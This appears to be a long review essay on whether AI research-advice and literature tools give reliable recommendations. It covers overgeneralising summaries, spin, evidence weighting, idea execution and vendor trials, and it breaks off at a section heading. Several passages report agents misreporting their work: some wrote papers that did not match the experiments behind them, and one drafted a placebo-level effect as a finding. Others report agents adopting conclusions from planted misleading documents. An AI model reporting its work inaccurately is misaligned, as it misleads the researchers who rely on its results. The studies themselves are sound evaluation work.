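Re-tests on this scale are expensive, so most papers never get one, and citation counts are a poor substitute for them. *An Audit of Machine Learning Experiments on Software Defect Prediction* (2026) covers 101 experiments from 2019 to 2023 on predicting which parts of a program contain bugs. Highly cited papers were no more reproducible than others and had no fewer problems. Journal papers were more reproducible than conference papers and had fewer problems. These results come from one small field, but they give little support to ranking papers by citations, as OpenScholar partly does.

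AI agents can now attempt some of this checking. *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (2026) describes an agent that tried to reproduce 133 results from a conference's papers. The run failed for 85 of them, but in 68 of those cases the audit found nothing for the authors to fix, so a failed run is weak evidence against a result. The most common obstacle overall was a lack of time or computing power. A successful run doesn't prove a result either, since three of the 48 successful runs still needed correction because the output was incomplete or didn't match the paper.

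*RECLAIM* (2026) sets a stricter task. An agent has to reproduce a paper's central claim within a fixed computing budget, and a separate auditor traces every number to the command that produced it. However, the agent runs the smallest meaningful experiment, and the optimizer results suggest that this is a limitation, because a gain of 1.4 times on a small model can be reproducible and still shrink to 1.1 times on a larger one.

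### The missing failures

A search for methods that improve training finds papers that report improvements. A team that tries a technique and sees no gain often publishes nothing, or mentions the attempt in one line of an appendix. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 40 teams try a useless technique and each has a 1 in 20 chance of seeing a gain by luck. On average, two will see one. If only those two publish, a search returns two favourable papers and no unfavourable ones, although nobody was dishonest.

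Medical papers can also contain spin, which is reporting that makes a treatment seem more beneficial than the evidence supports. *Caught in the Web of Words* (Yun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites an earlier finding that about 60% of abstracts contained spin in a sample of trials whose main result was not statistically significant. A system that reads only those abstracts would find few signs that the treatments had failed their main test.

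Some poor results for a method are published, in later papers that use it as a baseline. But researchers have little reason to tune a baseline well, so the literature probably overstates a method when it is new and understates it once others are trying to replace it. Independent re-tests avoid both problems, but a search may find one re-test among dozens of papers that promote the method.

### Summaries that lose the conditions

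Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, tested whether language models broaden a finding when they summarise it. They collected 4,900 summaries from ten models: 4,300 of abstracts and 600 of full medical articles. The texts came from leading journals such as *Nature*, *Science* and *The Lancet*.

Two researchers marked each original and each summary as "generalised" if its conclusions did any of the following:

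- It described a whole category without saying how many of its members the result applied to. Such a statement is called a generic. "Statins reduce heart attacks" is one.
- It reported the result in the present tense, as a standing fact, and not in the past tense, as something observed in one sample.
- It recommended an action.

A third researcher, who didn't know where the texts came from, marked 100 of them and mostly agreed.

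In one trial of young people with type 2 diabetes, specific weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks. The abstract also reported no effect on body mass index. LLaMA 3.3's summary described dulaglutide as an effective and safe option for such patients, but omitted the doses, the 26-week period and the body mass index result.

The table shows how many of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion, and how many of the newer models' summaries of them did. The models received one of three instructions: simply to summarise, to work step by step, or to avoid introducing inaccuracies.

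| Text | Simple request | Step by step | Avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original abstracts | 20% | | |
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | not tested | not tested |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |

Asking for accuracy made most models more likely to overgeneralise. Across the abstract summaries, it roughly doubled the odds of a generalised conclusion, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the exception. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have triggered the overgeneralising, but they did not test this. They also suspect that training rewards confident, widely applicable answers. Lowering the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is, cut the odds by 76%, but ordinary chat products usually don't let users change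 this setting.

Peters and Chin-Yee recommend Claude for summaries because its results did not differ significantly from the originals. The evidence for recommending the newer version, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is weak because its difference from the originals, at 40%, fell just short of statistical significance, while ChatGPT-4.5's, at 41%, just reached it.

For the full articles, the study compared the AI summaries with ones that medical experts had written for the newsletter *NEJM Journal Watch*. The experts' summaries were not significantly more general than the articles. The odds of a generalised conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. These experts write for other doctors, though, and a university press office might have generalised more.

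Many of the changes may be harmless. In the detailed figures for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries always equals the number that switched from past to present tense. "Coffee did not increase extra heartbeats" and "coffee does not increase extra heartbeats" count as different, though the second would mislead few readers. The study also compared each summary only with its source, so it does not show how many of the broader claims were false. The headline percentages don't separate changes of tense from the loss of a dose or patient group, which is more serious.

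Nobody appears to have repeated this test on models from 2026, so it is unclear whether the effect persists. In the nearest follow-up, *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) asked 432 people, ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 to rate 18 research conclusions, each worded as a generic, in the past tense or with a hedge such as "might". The models rated the conclusions as more generalisable and credible than either laypeople or experts did, although the researchers had expected laypeople to read them most broadly. This suggests that the tendency survived into later models, but the study tested how they rate sentences, not how they write summaries. DeepSeek often justified its ratings by pointing to related findings or scientific consensus, so some of the high ratings may have been right.

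*SciZoom* (2026) gives a more favourable result. Two annotators checked 223 statements that a language model had written about the contributions of 50 machine learning papers. They judged 91.7% fully supported by the paper and the rest only partly supported. However, because the annotators compared the statements with the papers, a statement that accurately repeated a paper's overstated claim would still count as supported.

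### How the losses add up

The following example is invented. It traces one result from a paper's table to a cited recommendation.

| Where it appears | Sentence | What it has lost |
|---|---|---|
| Table in the paper | In three runs on web text, a 130-million-parameter model needed 12% less text with Method X than with AdamW (95% interval: 1% to 23%). | |
| Abstract | Method X reduced the text needed to train a 130-million-parameter model by 12%. | The dataset and the uncertainty |
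| AI summary | Method X reduces the text needed to train language models by 12%. | The model size and the past tense |
| Recommendation | Use Method X to cut your training costs by 12%. | The difference between text and cost |

Each sentence is close to the one above it, so a check that compares neighbouring rows might find nothing wrong. The gap is obvious only between the first row and the last, where a saving that might have been as small as 1%, on one small model and one kind of text, has become a promise about the user's budget. If the AdamW in the table was badly tuned, the 12% was too high before anyone summarised it.

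Yun and colleagues tested part of this chain using 30 real abstracts of cancer trials, each containing spin, and versions that earlier researchers had rewritten to remove it. One original described a treatment as at least as effective as its comparator, while the rewritten version described it as not more effective. Both reported the same difference in how long patients went before the disease progressed, and that difference was not statistically significant.

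Yun and colleagues asked 22 models, none newer than early 2025, to rate the benefit of each treatment from 0 to 10. On average, the models rated the treatment 3.38 points higher when the abstract contained spin. Some difference is reasonable, because the two versions did not always report the same results. One original, for example, emphasised a gain in a subgroup of women, while the neutral version reported no significant gain overall. But human experts in the earlier study read the same pairs and showed a difference of only 0.71 points.

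The models also carried the spin into their rewrites of the abstracts for the general public. Based on these rewrites, three evaluator models rated the treatments 2.47 to 4.32 points higher when the original abstract contained spin. The study could not determine whether the rewriting made the spin worse or only preserved it.

When asked to identify spin, the models were correct 67% of the time on average, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was correct 97% of the time. Telling the models to look for spin before rating the treatment reduced the difference in ratings from 3.38 to 1.14 points. This helped less on a second set of 150 abstracts from other medical fields, for which a language model had written the neutral versions. Asking a model to look for a specific fault seems to work better than the general request for accuracy that backfired in Peters and Chin-Yee's study, although the two studies used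 different models and tasks.

### Do the systems weigh the evidence?

A good adviser would give less weight to a small study with a poor baseline than to a large, careful one. Models respond to the quality of evidence, but not reliably.

Three AI chatbots were more likely to cite larger trials when answering medical questions. In *Do AI chatbots find what experts would?*, Liu, Jin and colleagues (2026) put questions from 20 new Cochrane reviews to Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 in July 2026, and checked which of the reviews' trials the chatbots cited at least once. Each doubling of a trial's size raised its odds of being cited by 50%. For example, if a trial with 100 patients had a 67% chance of being cited, one with 200 would have a 75% chance.

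Liu and colleagues call this a bias, but it may often be a useful one, because larger trials usually give more precise estimates. The chatbots may have picked large trials because they are easier to find, rather than by judging their quality. Fame does not seem to be the explanation. Trials with more citations per year appeared more often, but the link was no longer significant once Liu and colleagues accounted for size and other features.

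*Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?* (Polzak, Lozano and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct test, which gave 24 models the studies and asked them 284 questions drawn from 100 Cochrane reviews. The models had to decide whether a treatment made an outcome higher, lower or no different, or whether the effect was uncertain or the data insufficient. The best model, DeepSeek V3, matched the reviewers' conclusion 62.4% of the time.

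All the models did worst when the reviewers had concluded that the effect was uncertain. In those cases, the models tended to give a definite answer. A system that did this in a cited recommendation would suggest a treatment even though experts had looked at the same studies and couldn't tell whether it worked.

The models also had trouble when the reviewers had disagreed with the studies. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study pointed to the reviewers' answer and 41% of the time when none did. Polzak and colleagues interpret this as a lack of scepticism. Telling the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the pattern.

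The size of the drop is hard to interpret because DeepSeek V3 had also labelled which conclusion each study supported. If it misread a study, that study counted as disagreeing with the reviewers, and it would probably misread the study again in the main test. The models are also old now.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (Igoe, Grand and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models estimated the probability that a hypothesis in biology was true, such as whether a drug lowers the activity of a gene in a certain type of cancer cell. For each hypothesis, they received up to 16 results from related experiments, presented as short data entries without the persuasive prose of a paper.

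Given one true and one false hypothesis, Opus 5 would rate the true one as more likely about 75% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. But their probabilities were no more useful than answering 50% every time, mainly because they were too low. Telling the models to start from 50%, the actual share of true hypotheses, improved the probabilities only modestly and made the ranking worse.

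Igoe and colleagues also measured how far each new result moved a model. The odds of a claim with probability $p$ are $p/(1-p)$. If a result changes a model's odds from $o_1$ to $o_2$, the odds that the evidence justifies are on average

$$o_1 \times \left(\frac{o_2}{o_1}\right)^{\beta}.$$

Igoe and colleagues estimated $\beta$ by checking how often the hypotheses turned out to be true. A value of 1 means that the model updates by the right amount, and a value below 1 means that it overreacts. Suppose a result moves a model from 50% to 80%, so its odds rise from 1 to 4. If $\beta$ were 0.5, the odds should have risen only to 2, a probability of 67%. The models did overreact. They also gave too much weight to genome-wide summaries, which were only indirectly relevant to the question.

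Training can reduce these faults. Igoe and colleagues trained a much smaller open model to estimate probabilities, and it became better calibrated than both commercial models. When they trained it on two areas of biology and tested it on a third, its calibration held up, but it became much worse at telling true hypotheses from false ones. This suggests that judging evidence in a new field requires knowledge of that field.

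*Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested deep research agents with planted documents that argued for false conclusions. How often the agents adopted those conclusions depended on the apparent authority and style of the source, and adding more documents made little difference. When models checked the same documents separately, they consistently classified them as misleading. As with spin, the models could recognise the fault but did not always act on it. *DRNOISE* (2026) also found that agents do not consistently check the underlying records when a document offers a direct answer.

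Turning evidence into advice may be harder than any of the separate steps. *Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* describes a test in which models had to predict an update to a cancer treatment guideline before it was published. The trial results were already public, and the models extracted data and spotted errors very accurately, but they predicted the update correctly only 37% to 40% of the time.

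### Can reading many papers correct the error?

These systems can read far more papers than most users will, and disagreement between papers can expose an inflated claim. An engineer who reads only the Muon paper sees a twofold speed-up. A system that also retrieves the two re-tests has the evidence to report a much smaller gain that depends on model size and batch size. *MedMeta* (2026) provides some support for this. Models wrote better conclusions about medical evidence when they had the studies than when they worked from memory, and the stronger models seemed to benefit from having more studies. But every model accepted misinformation when the test's designers added it.

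Agreement between papers is weaker evidence if they share a source of error. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that a good synthesis should not count several papers as independent evidence when they analyse the same data. The same applies to papers that share a baseline. The papers on Sophia, Mars, Cautious AdamW, FOCUS and a method that varies the learning rate across a model's blocks all claimed twofold speed-ups, and according to Wen and colleagues they all used the GPT-3 settings. A system would have to compare the experimental details of all five papers to discover this, and the abstracts are unlikely to include those details. A system that only counted papers would find five in favour of a twofold speed-up and one against.

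## Does following the advice lead to better results?

Advice can be relevant, up to date and faithful to its source, and still fail when someone tries it. Following the advice and measuring the result takes time and money, so many evaluations ask people to rate the advice instead, and the ratings tend to be high. The few tests that measure results also mostly favour the advice. However, the tests closest to everyday use come from companies promoting their own products, and these tests rarely include repeat runs to show how much the outcome varies.

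### Advice that researchers rate highly

Omakase has some of the most careful ratings. It turns a researcher's project document into literature questions, then turns the resulting reports into suggestions. A language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in the final version) infers the project's stage to decide what to ask. Omakase sends out only a varied subset of its questions, ranks the suggestions by relevance, actionability and diversity, and leaves out any the user has already seen.

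Siangliulue and colleagues tested this version with 11 researchers, mostly PhD students, who each supplied a document from a current project. Omakase produced 12 questions per project, and each question led to a long report and a short suggestion. Because reports take much longer to read than suggestions, participants first picked the two sections of each report that looked most useful. They then rated the suggestion and both sections from 1 to 7, without knowing which system wrote which. One participant submitted documents in the wrong order, so this comparison includes only the other ten.

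| Quality | Omakase's suggestion | Section the participant expected to be most useful | Higher-rated of the two sections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 5.87 | 5.22 | no significant difference |
| Actionable | 6.01 | 4.15 | 4.75 |
| Timely | 5.50 | 4.88 | no significant difference |

The large gap in actionability doesn't show that Omakase's advice was better, because participants rated how far they agreed that a response "suggests concrete actions I can take". A suggestion to adopt an unsuitable baseline fits that description as well as a good suggestion does, and Omakase selects its suggestions partly for this quality. The blinding was probably weak too, because a short instruction about one's own project is easy to tell apart from a section of a literature review. Omakase's advantage in relevance disappeared once participants could draw on two sections, so its main benefit may be that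 it saves reading.

Condensing a report into an instruction also caused problems. One participant complained that Omakase sometimes made a "leap" too early, which led to weak suggestions. The long report included the more cautious finding that nothing quite comparable existed, which the participant considered more accurate. That finding is useful but hard to turn into a suggestion. Another participant received advice about a topic they had explored briefly and dropped.

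Others benefited without necessarily adopting any suggestions. Three said the suggestions alerted them to choices in their experiments that they hadn't considered, and one said the questions kept them from overclaiming.

Siangliulue and colleagues did not track which suggestions the researchers adopted or whether they succeeded, and they acknowledge that the evaluation did not cover use over a project's lifetime.

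### Ideas before and after someone tries them

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how well such ratings predict success, using research ideas that reviewers had already scored. Si and colleagues randomly assigned each of 43 experienced researchers an idea for a study of language models. A system built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24 of the ideas, and human experts had written the other 19. The researchers, who didn't know which kind they had, spent an average of 103 hours running the experiments and each wrote a short paper. Then 58 expert reviewers scored the papers and code, also without knowing where the ideas came from.

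| Score (1 to 10) | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | AI ideas, before | AI ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

The AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ideas on all four measures before anyone ran the experiments, but lower on all four afterwards. Their effectiveness score fell by 1.88 points, compared with 0.05 for the human ideas.

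The AI ideas clearly lost their lead, but the study doesn't show that they ended up worse. If each of the 181 reviews is counted separately, the human ideas finished significantly ahead on every measure in the table except novelty. But four or five people reviewed each project, and scores for the same project are not independent. If each idea is counted once instead, the final scores don't differ significantly, though the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more.

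Si and colleagues checked whether the people carrying out the ideas had made the AI ones worse by changing them. These people made about three changes to each idea in both groups, all to experimental details such as datasets or sample sizes. For six AI ideas, they replaced a planned evaluation by human judges with an automatic one to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the result.

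A better explanation is that the reviewers had more to judge once the experiments had been run. When they read the proposals, they often assumed that the method would work. One wrote that a proposal would make a solid paper if the experiments succeeded, but that success was hard to predict. Reviewers who had the results noticed that one method barely improved on a simple prompt, that another cost too much to run, and that some had been tested only against the simplest baselines.

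The size of the fall may not apply to cited recommendations today. The ideas tested were new prompting techniques, and advice to use an established method should be safer because someone has already tried it. The AI ideas also came from a 2024 model, and current models are much stronger. A more general warning is that scores before and after execution were only weakly correlated in most cases, and all of Omakase's ratings were made before execution. The AI proposals rated most exciting tended to become the less exciting papers.

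Finished papers can also look better than the work behind them. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three coding agents, Claude Code, Codex and Kimi Code, write 117 computer science papers. A reviewer that saw only the manuscripts scored Claude Code's papers about as high as the average human submission to a leading conference. Scores fell sharply when AI reviewers could also inspect the code and results. Of Kimi Code's papers, 77% did not match the underlying work, compared with 5% of Codex's.

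Predictions are more accurate when the advice is a specific change to a program with a measurable score. *Rehearse* (Ji and Ding, 2026) studied agents that repeatedly modify machine learning code, run it, and keep whatever improves the result. Ji and Ding collected 296 pairs of changes in which one had helped and the other had not, and asked language models to pick the better one from a description. When the models gave a consistent answer, they were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

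On a slightly larger set, their accuracy fell from 82.8% at the start of a project to 56.9% once the agent had made three or more successful changes. About 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds, with an average gain of 3.6%, but from the sixth round on only 43% helped, and the average gain was 0.3%. Advice is therefore hardest to judge late in a project, when fewer changes work and a good suggestion would be most valuable.

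When ideas are easy to test, an agent can find good ones without accurately predicting which will work. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* describes a system that runs its own ideas as experiments and builds on those that work. Within ten rounds, it found training methods that substantially outperformed standard baselines. A bad suggestion does much less harm to a user who can try it in five minutes than to a researcher who spends 100 hours on it.

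### Paper Lantern's trial

The batch-size advice came from a trial of this kind. In March 2026, Paper Lantern compared two runs of autoresearch, a framework by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy in which a coding agent changes a training program, trains a model for five minutes, and keeps the change if the model improves. Both runs used the same agent, Claude Code, started from the same model of about seven million parameters, and included 100 experiments each. The agent could search the web in both runs, but in only one could it also use Paper Lantern, which it consulted before each new idea.

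The trial measured loss in bits per byte, the average number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text it wasn't trained on, so lower is better. The starting model scored 0.577. The agent with the tool reduced this to 0.553 (a 4.05% improvement), and the agent without it reduced it to 0.556 (3.67%).

Paper Lantern then trained the best configuration from each run for two hours. The one found with the tool reached 0.4475, which is 3.2% lower than the other's 0.4624. The gap had been 2.1% after one hour and 2.7% after 90 minutes. The company concludes that its tool found a fundamentally better configuration and that larger models would benefit more. It did not test larger models, and Wen and colleagues found that the advantage of the optimizers they re-tested shrank as models grew.

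This evidence comes from the vendor and, more seriously, from only one run per condition. Two runs of the same agent can turn out differently even with identical tools, because the language model phrases its ideas differently each time, training involves randomness, and one lucky early change affects everything the agent tries afterwards.

*Automating ML for Science* (2026) shows how much an agent's results can vary between runs under the same conditions. Claude Opus 4.6 attempted each problem four times. On one problem, the runs changed the score by 0.8%, 0.5%, 0.9% and −0.3%. On another, most of the gain depended on finding a non-obvious way to reformulate the training objective, which the agent did in only two of the four runs. Variation was largest where success depended on an insight, which is the kind of help a literature tool is meant to provide. Prime Intellect, an AI company, has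 had agents compete to train a small language model quickly. It reports that real improvements in this task are hard to tell from random variation, so it repeats most runs at least three times.

One run per condition is not enough, because identical runs can also give different results. If the results of identical runs have a standard deviation of $\sigma$, the difference between two of them has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$. Paper Lantern's two runs differed by $4.05 - 3.67 = 0.38$ percentage points. If $\sigma$ is 0.3 points, $\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$ is 0.42, and two runs with the same tool would differ by 0.38 points or more about 37% of the time. If $\sigma$ is only 0.1 points, that would happen less than 1% of the time. Both values of $\sigma$ are invented, because $\sigma$ can't be estimated from a single run of each kind.

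The two-hour result does not solve this problem, because each configuration came from a single search. The gap was larger and grew steadily, so one configuration is probably better than the other, and training both again would confirm it. But if one agent had a lucky search, its configuration would do better every time someone retrained it, whether or not the tool had helped. Testing the tool requires repeating the whole search of 100 experiments.

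Both of the shorter gains may also be too high, because each agent kept the changes that scored best on the same test text, and some of those scores will have been good by luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured this effect in a program that repeatedly rewrites a language model's instructions and keeps the best version. When the program compared versions on 16 examples, the scores implied gains of 25 points on two tasks, but the real gains on new examples were 1.6 and 4.1 points. With 256 examples, the implied gains were 3.0 and 3.7 points and the real ones 0.8 and 1.9. The error in the Paper Lantern trial may be much smaller, depending on how much text it used for testing.

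### What the trial attributes to the papers

Paper Lantern gives conflicting accounts of what happened when the agent without its tool halved the batch size. In one part of the post, that agent "failed" because it didn't know how to adjust the learning rate. Elsewhere, including in the appendix, halving the batch size is the largest single improvement of that agent's run. The agent may have failed at first and succeeded later, but the post doesn't describe that. The conflict matters because the example is meant to show what the research added.

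Both agents also benefited from smaller batches, gradient clipping, tuning weight decay (a setting that keeps parameters small), and a component called SwiGLU. Paper Lantern traces every improvement in its own run to a paper, but the other agent found several of the same techniques without citing any. Some of the cited papers may therefore have supported ideas that the agent would have tried anyway.

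How often each agent looked things up might also explain any real difference. The agent with the tool consulted it before every new idea, while the other agent had web search but drew its ideas from training data. The tool may have better papers or better advice than a web search, or an agent may simply do better if it looks something up before each experiment. If the second is true, telling the agent to search the web every time might produce the same gain.

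### Nine programming tasks

In April 2026, Paper Lantern published a second comparison, covering nine everyday programming tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote programs once with the research tool and once without it. The programs passed the work to a cheaper model, Gemini Flash 3.

| Task | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative change | Main change to the program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting data from PDFs | 0.318 | 0.572 | +80% | Read by section, then check against the source |
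| Extracting contract clauses | 0.444 | 0.764 | +72% | Select relevant sections, then check |
| Choosing examples for a prompt | 0.193 | 0.324 | +68% | Choose more varied examples |
| Writing software tests | 0.625 | 0.870 | +39% | List possible bugs in the prompt |
| Classifying products | 0.505 | 0.666 | +32% | Look up similar labelled products |
| Reviewing code | 0.351 | 0.395 | +13% | Keep issues found in at least two of three passes |
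| Writing database queries | 0.650 | 0.690 | +6% | Take the most common of seven answers |
| Choosing which model to use | 0.744 | 0.761 | +2% | Test the choice on many splits of the data |
| Scoring summaries | 0.623 | 0.633 | +2% | Judge each quality separately |

The percentages are relative to the first score, so the 80% gain on PDFs means that the share of correctly extracted fields rose from about 32% to 57%, or by 25 percentage points. That gain and the 32-point gain on contracts are both large, and they are much less likely to be due to chance than a gap of 0.38 points. The gains at the bottom of the table are only one or two points, and repeating the comparison could easily reverse them. The company published all nine results and the code, so outsiders can run the comparison again.

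The largest gains may be due more to flaws in the first program than to the papers. For long PDFs, the program without the tool kept the first 60,000 characters and the last 20,000 and dropped the middle. The model could have read the whole document, so no research was needed to fix this. Paper Lantern itself notes that the biggest gains came where the original approach was structurally wrong. An instruction to look for flaws in the first design might have led to the same fix.

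Many of the improved programs also did more work, such as generating seven answers instead of one, reviewing the code three times, or adding a round of checking. These techniques are sensible, but they use more computing time, and a fair comparison would give the program without the tool the same amount.

The database task is better evidence that research access helped. Without the tool, the agent tried having the model reason step by step and having it revise its own answers, but neither beat the original program. With the tool, the agent found the voting method and gained four points. But the tool also suggested having the model refine its own answers, which made the results worse.

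### SkyPilot's experiment

SkyPilot, a company whose software runs jobs on cloud computers, describes a similar experiment in *research driven agents*. Its agent, also Claude Code, tried to speed up llama.cpp, an open-source program that runs language models on ordinary computers. The agent ran more than 30 experiments in about three hours, for about $29, and kept five changes. SkyPilot reports that these changes made text generation 15% faster on an Intel processor and 5% faster on an ARM one.

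At first, the agent worked only from the program's code. It tried to speed up the innermost calculations, but four such changes altered the speed by −2.8% to 0.9%, which was within measurement noise. The agent worked out that text generation was limited by how fast the computer could read data from memory, so faster arithmetic could not help much. It then read papers, studied rival programs, and began looking for steps it could merge so that the computer would read the data fewer times.

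SkyPilot attributes the agent's better ideas to the research phase, but it did not include a parallel run without that phase. The agent also learned from its first failures, which alone may have changed its direction.

SkyPilot found that studying other versions of the program was more productive than searching arXiv and contributed directly to two of the five changes. For instance, the agent noticed that llama.cpp already merged two steps when running on graphics cards but not on ordinary processors. One arXiv paper proposed merging a much larger group of steps, but when the agent tried part of this, the program crashed because of how it stored the model.

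The 15% figure is very uncertain. On the Intel processor, the original program generated 41.37 tokens per second with a standard deviation of 19.24 over five repetitions, and the improved one generated 47.62 with a standard deviation of 0.59. The standard error of the first average is about $19.24/\sqrt{5} = 8.6$, which is larger than the gain of 6.25. SkyPilot advises trusting a result only if the standard deviation is below 2% of the average, but it was 47% for the original program.

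Both measurements used an optional feature called flash attention, which the agent's most important change was designed to speed up. In an earlier test with that feature off, the original program generated 48.90 tokens per second, slightly more than the improved version did with it on. The machines may have differed between the tests, but a user could not count on faster text generation. The effect on prompt-reading speed was steadier and much smaller, at 1% to 2%. SkyPilot warns that the machines' performance varied too much for readers to rely on the exact percentages, but it is confident that the changes help.

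### Switching the literature on and off

A more direct way to measure the value of papers is to change only a system's access to them. In *PACE*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this with an agent that proves mathematical theorems. They gave it 51 results from 24 published papers, mostly on optimization, without the proofs. The agent attempted all 51 under each of three conditions: no web access, live web search, and a search tool that returned only the titles, abstracts and publication details of arXiv papers from before a cutoff date. Another language model graded the proofs.

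| Access | Average proof score (out of 100) | Complete proofs |
|---|---|---|
| No web | 70.28 | 18 of 51 |
| Older abstracts only | 75.16 | 20 of 51 |
| Live web search | 80.82 | 29 of 51 |

Older abstracts raised the score by about five points but led to only two more complete proofs, which could easily be chance. Live search led to nine more complete proofs than the older abstracts did. But with live search the agent could also find the published proofs themselves, so nobody can tell how many of the extra proofs it built with help from related work and how many it copied or adapted. Live search also gave the agent the full text of papers, which may have helped in legitimate ways.

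Whether finding the answer counts as cheating depends on what the test is meant to measure. A test of how well an agent uses related work on an unsolved problem has to exclude the solution. But most people who ask for advice would be happy to learn that someone has already solved their problem. If a solution has been published, the score with live search may be more realistic for them.

Other experiments keep the system's access to papers and change something else. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2026), in *The Between-Round Decision in Autonomous Research*, built an agent that reads arXiv papers, turns them into ideas and tests the ideas in experiments. One task was to forecast a series of measurements, and the baseline's average error was 0.4382. In the first three rounds, the agent tried nine candidates based on three strong published designs, and none beat the baseline. It then looked for a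 method that used the relations between the measured variables. The resulting method reduced the error to 0.4226, and later rounds reduced it to 0.4172.

The published designs may work well in other settings, or the agent may have implemented them badly. Either way, advice to use one of them would have been well supported by the literature but would have failed here.

Wang and colleagues then varied how much the agent could see of its own earlier results. The error was 0.4299 with no history, 0.4244 with only the last round, and 0.4172 with the full history. Each figure is the best result from its condition, so chance may have contributed to the differences. Still, they suggest that an agent makes better use of papers when it can see what has already failed. The agent had papers in every condition, so the comparison doesn't show what the papers contributed.

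### A trial that would settle more

A convincing trial could use the same kind of five-minute experiments as Paper Lantern's, with four versions of the same agent:

| Condition | What the agent can use | What a comparison with the advice tool would show |
|---|---|---|
| Advice tool | Cited recommendations and web search | |
| Web search | Plain web search, with an instruction to search before each idea | Whether the tool is better than ordinary searching |
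| Irrelevant papers | Web search and the same tool, writing its advice from papers that don't help | Whether the content of the papers matters |
| No search | Only what the model learned in training | Whether looking things up helps at all |

The irrelevant papers act as a placebo. Advice from a second language model might help only because it makes the agent stop and consider several options, and the placebo interrupts the agent in the same way. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) shows how such a control can change a conclusion. An AI research agent tested whether adding embeddings improved a model, and scrambled embeddings changed the results as much as the real ones did. The change was therefore not evidence that the information in the embeddings helped, but the agent's draft still presented it as a finding.

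The placebo has to be convincing, because an agent will ignore advice based on papers about an obviously different subject. The papers that researchers rejected in ScholarCatalyst would work better, because they were as similar to the research question as the helpful ones. The trial's designers also need to check that the placebo works as planned. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested a gate that can block an AI writer's changes to the numbers in a paper, and compared it with a placebo meant to block such changes at random, at the same rate. In the first attempt, the placebo never blocked anything, so the researchers had to rerun that part.

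Beating the placebo would not be enough to recommend the tool, because useless advice can make results worse by wasting experiments. The comparison with plain web search matters more to someone deciding whether to pay for the tool.

All four versions need equal budgets. Running the same number of experiments isn't enough if one agent also has a second model reading hundreds of papers for it. Prime Intellect compares agents at equal time, equal numbers of experiments and equal amounts of generated text. A trial of an advice tool could do the same if it also counted the text the tool generates.

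Every version also needs repeated runs. The standard formula for the number of runs per condition is

$$n = \frac{2\sigma^2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2}{\Delta^2},$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference one wants to detect and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between identical runs. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution. For the usual choices, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, they are 1.96 and 0.84, so $n$ is about $15.7\,\sigma^2/\Delta^2$. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to training language models by reinforcement learning, applies the formula to runs that vary by about 5 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points takes 16 runs per condition, and a gain of 2 points takes about 99.

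Detecting a difference half as large takes four times as many runs. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites an analysis of coding agents on a standard set of 500 programming problems, where it took about 9 runs to detect a gain of 2 points and 36 to detect a gain of 1 point.

For Paper Lantern's gap of 0.38 points, the formula gives 10 runs per condition if $\sigma$ is 0.3 points and 109 if it is 1 point. A few preliminary runs would show which value of $\sigma$ is closer. With 10 runs for each of the four conditions and 100 experiments per run, the trial would take 4,000 five-minute experiments, or about two weeks on one machine. That is feasible, since Ji and Ding used 4,000 training runs to test their own change to this kind of loop.

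Evaluators should also test the final configurations on data that the agents never used to choose between changes, so that picking the luckiest score doesn't inflate the results. Because an agent might find a published solution to the exact task, one set of runs could use only papers from before a cutoff, as in PACE, and another could use live search. Someone other than the vendor should choose the tasks, and they should be varied, because even a hundred runs on one small model would not show whether the tool helps with databases or contracts.

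Advice to human researchers is much harder to test this way. Si and colleagues paid their participants $20 an hour plus $600 for finishing, which comes to about $2,660 for an average project and $114,000 for all 43, excluding computing and reviews. The study was still too small to determine which group's ideas were better in the end. A trial of Omakase that followed each project to its results would cost a similar amount and take months.

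## Do users check the citations, and how do citations affect trust?

Few trials measure whether advice works, so most users have to judge a recommendation by the answer and the papers it cites. A citation lets them check a claim, but it can also make the claim more convincing to people who don't check. Usage logs and experiments suggest most people check only a small share of the citations they see.

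### What Asta's users asked for and opened

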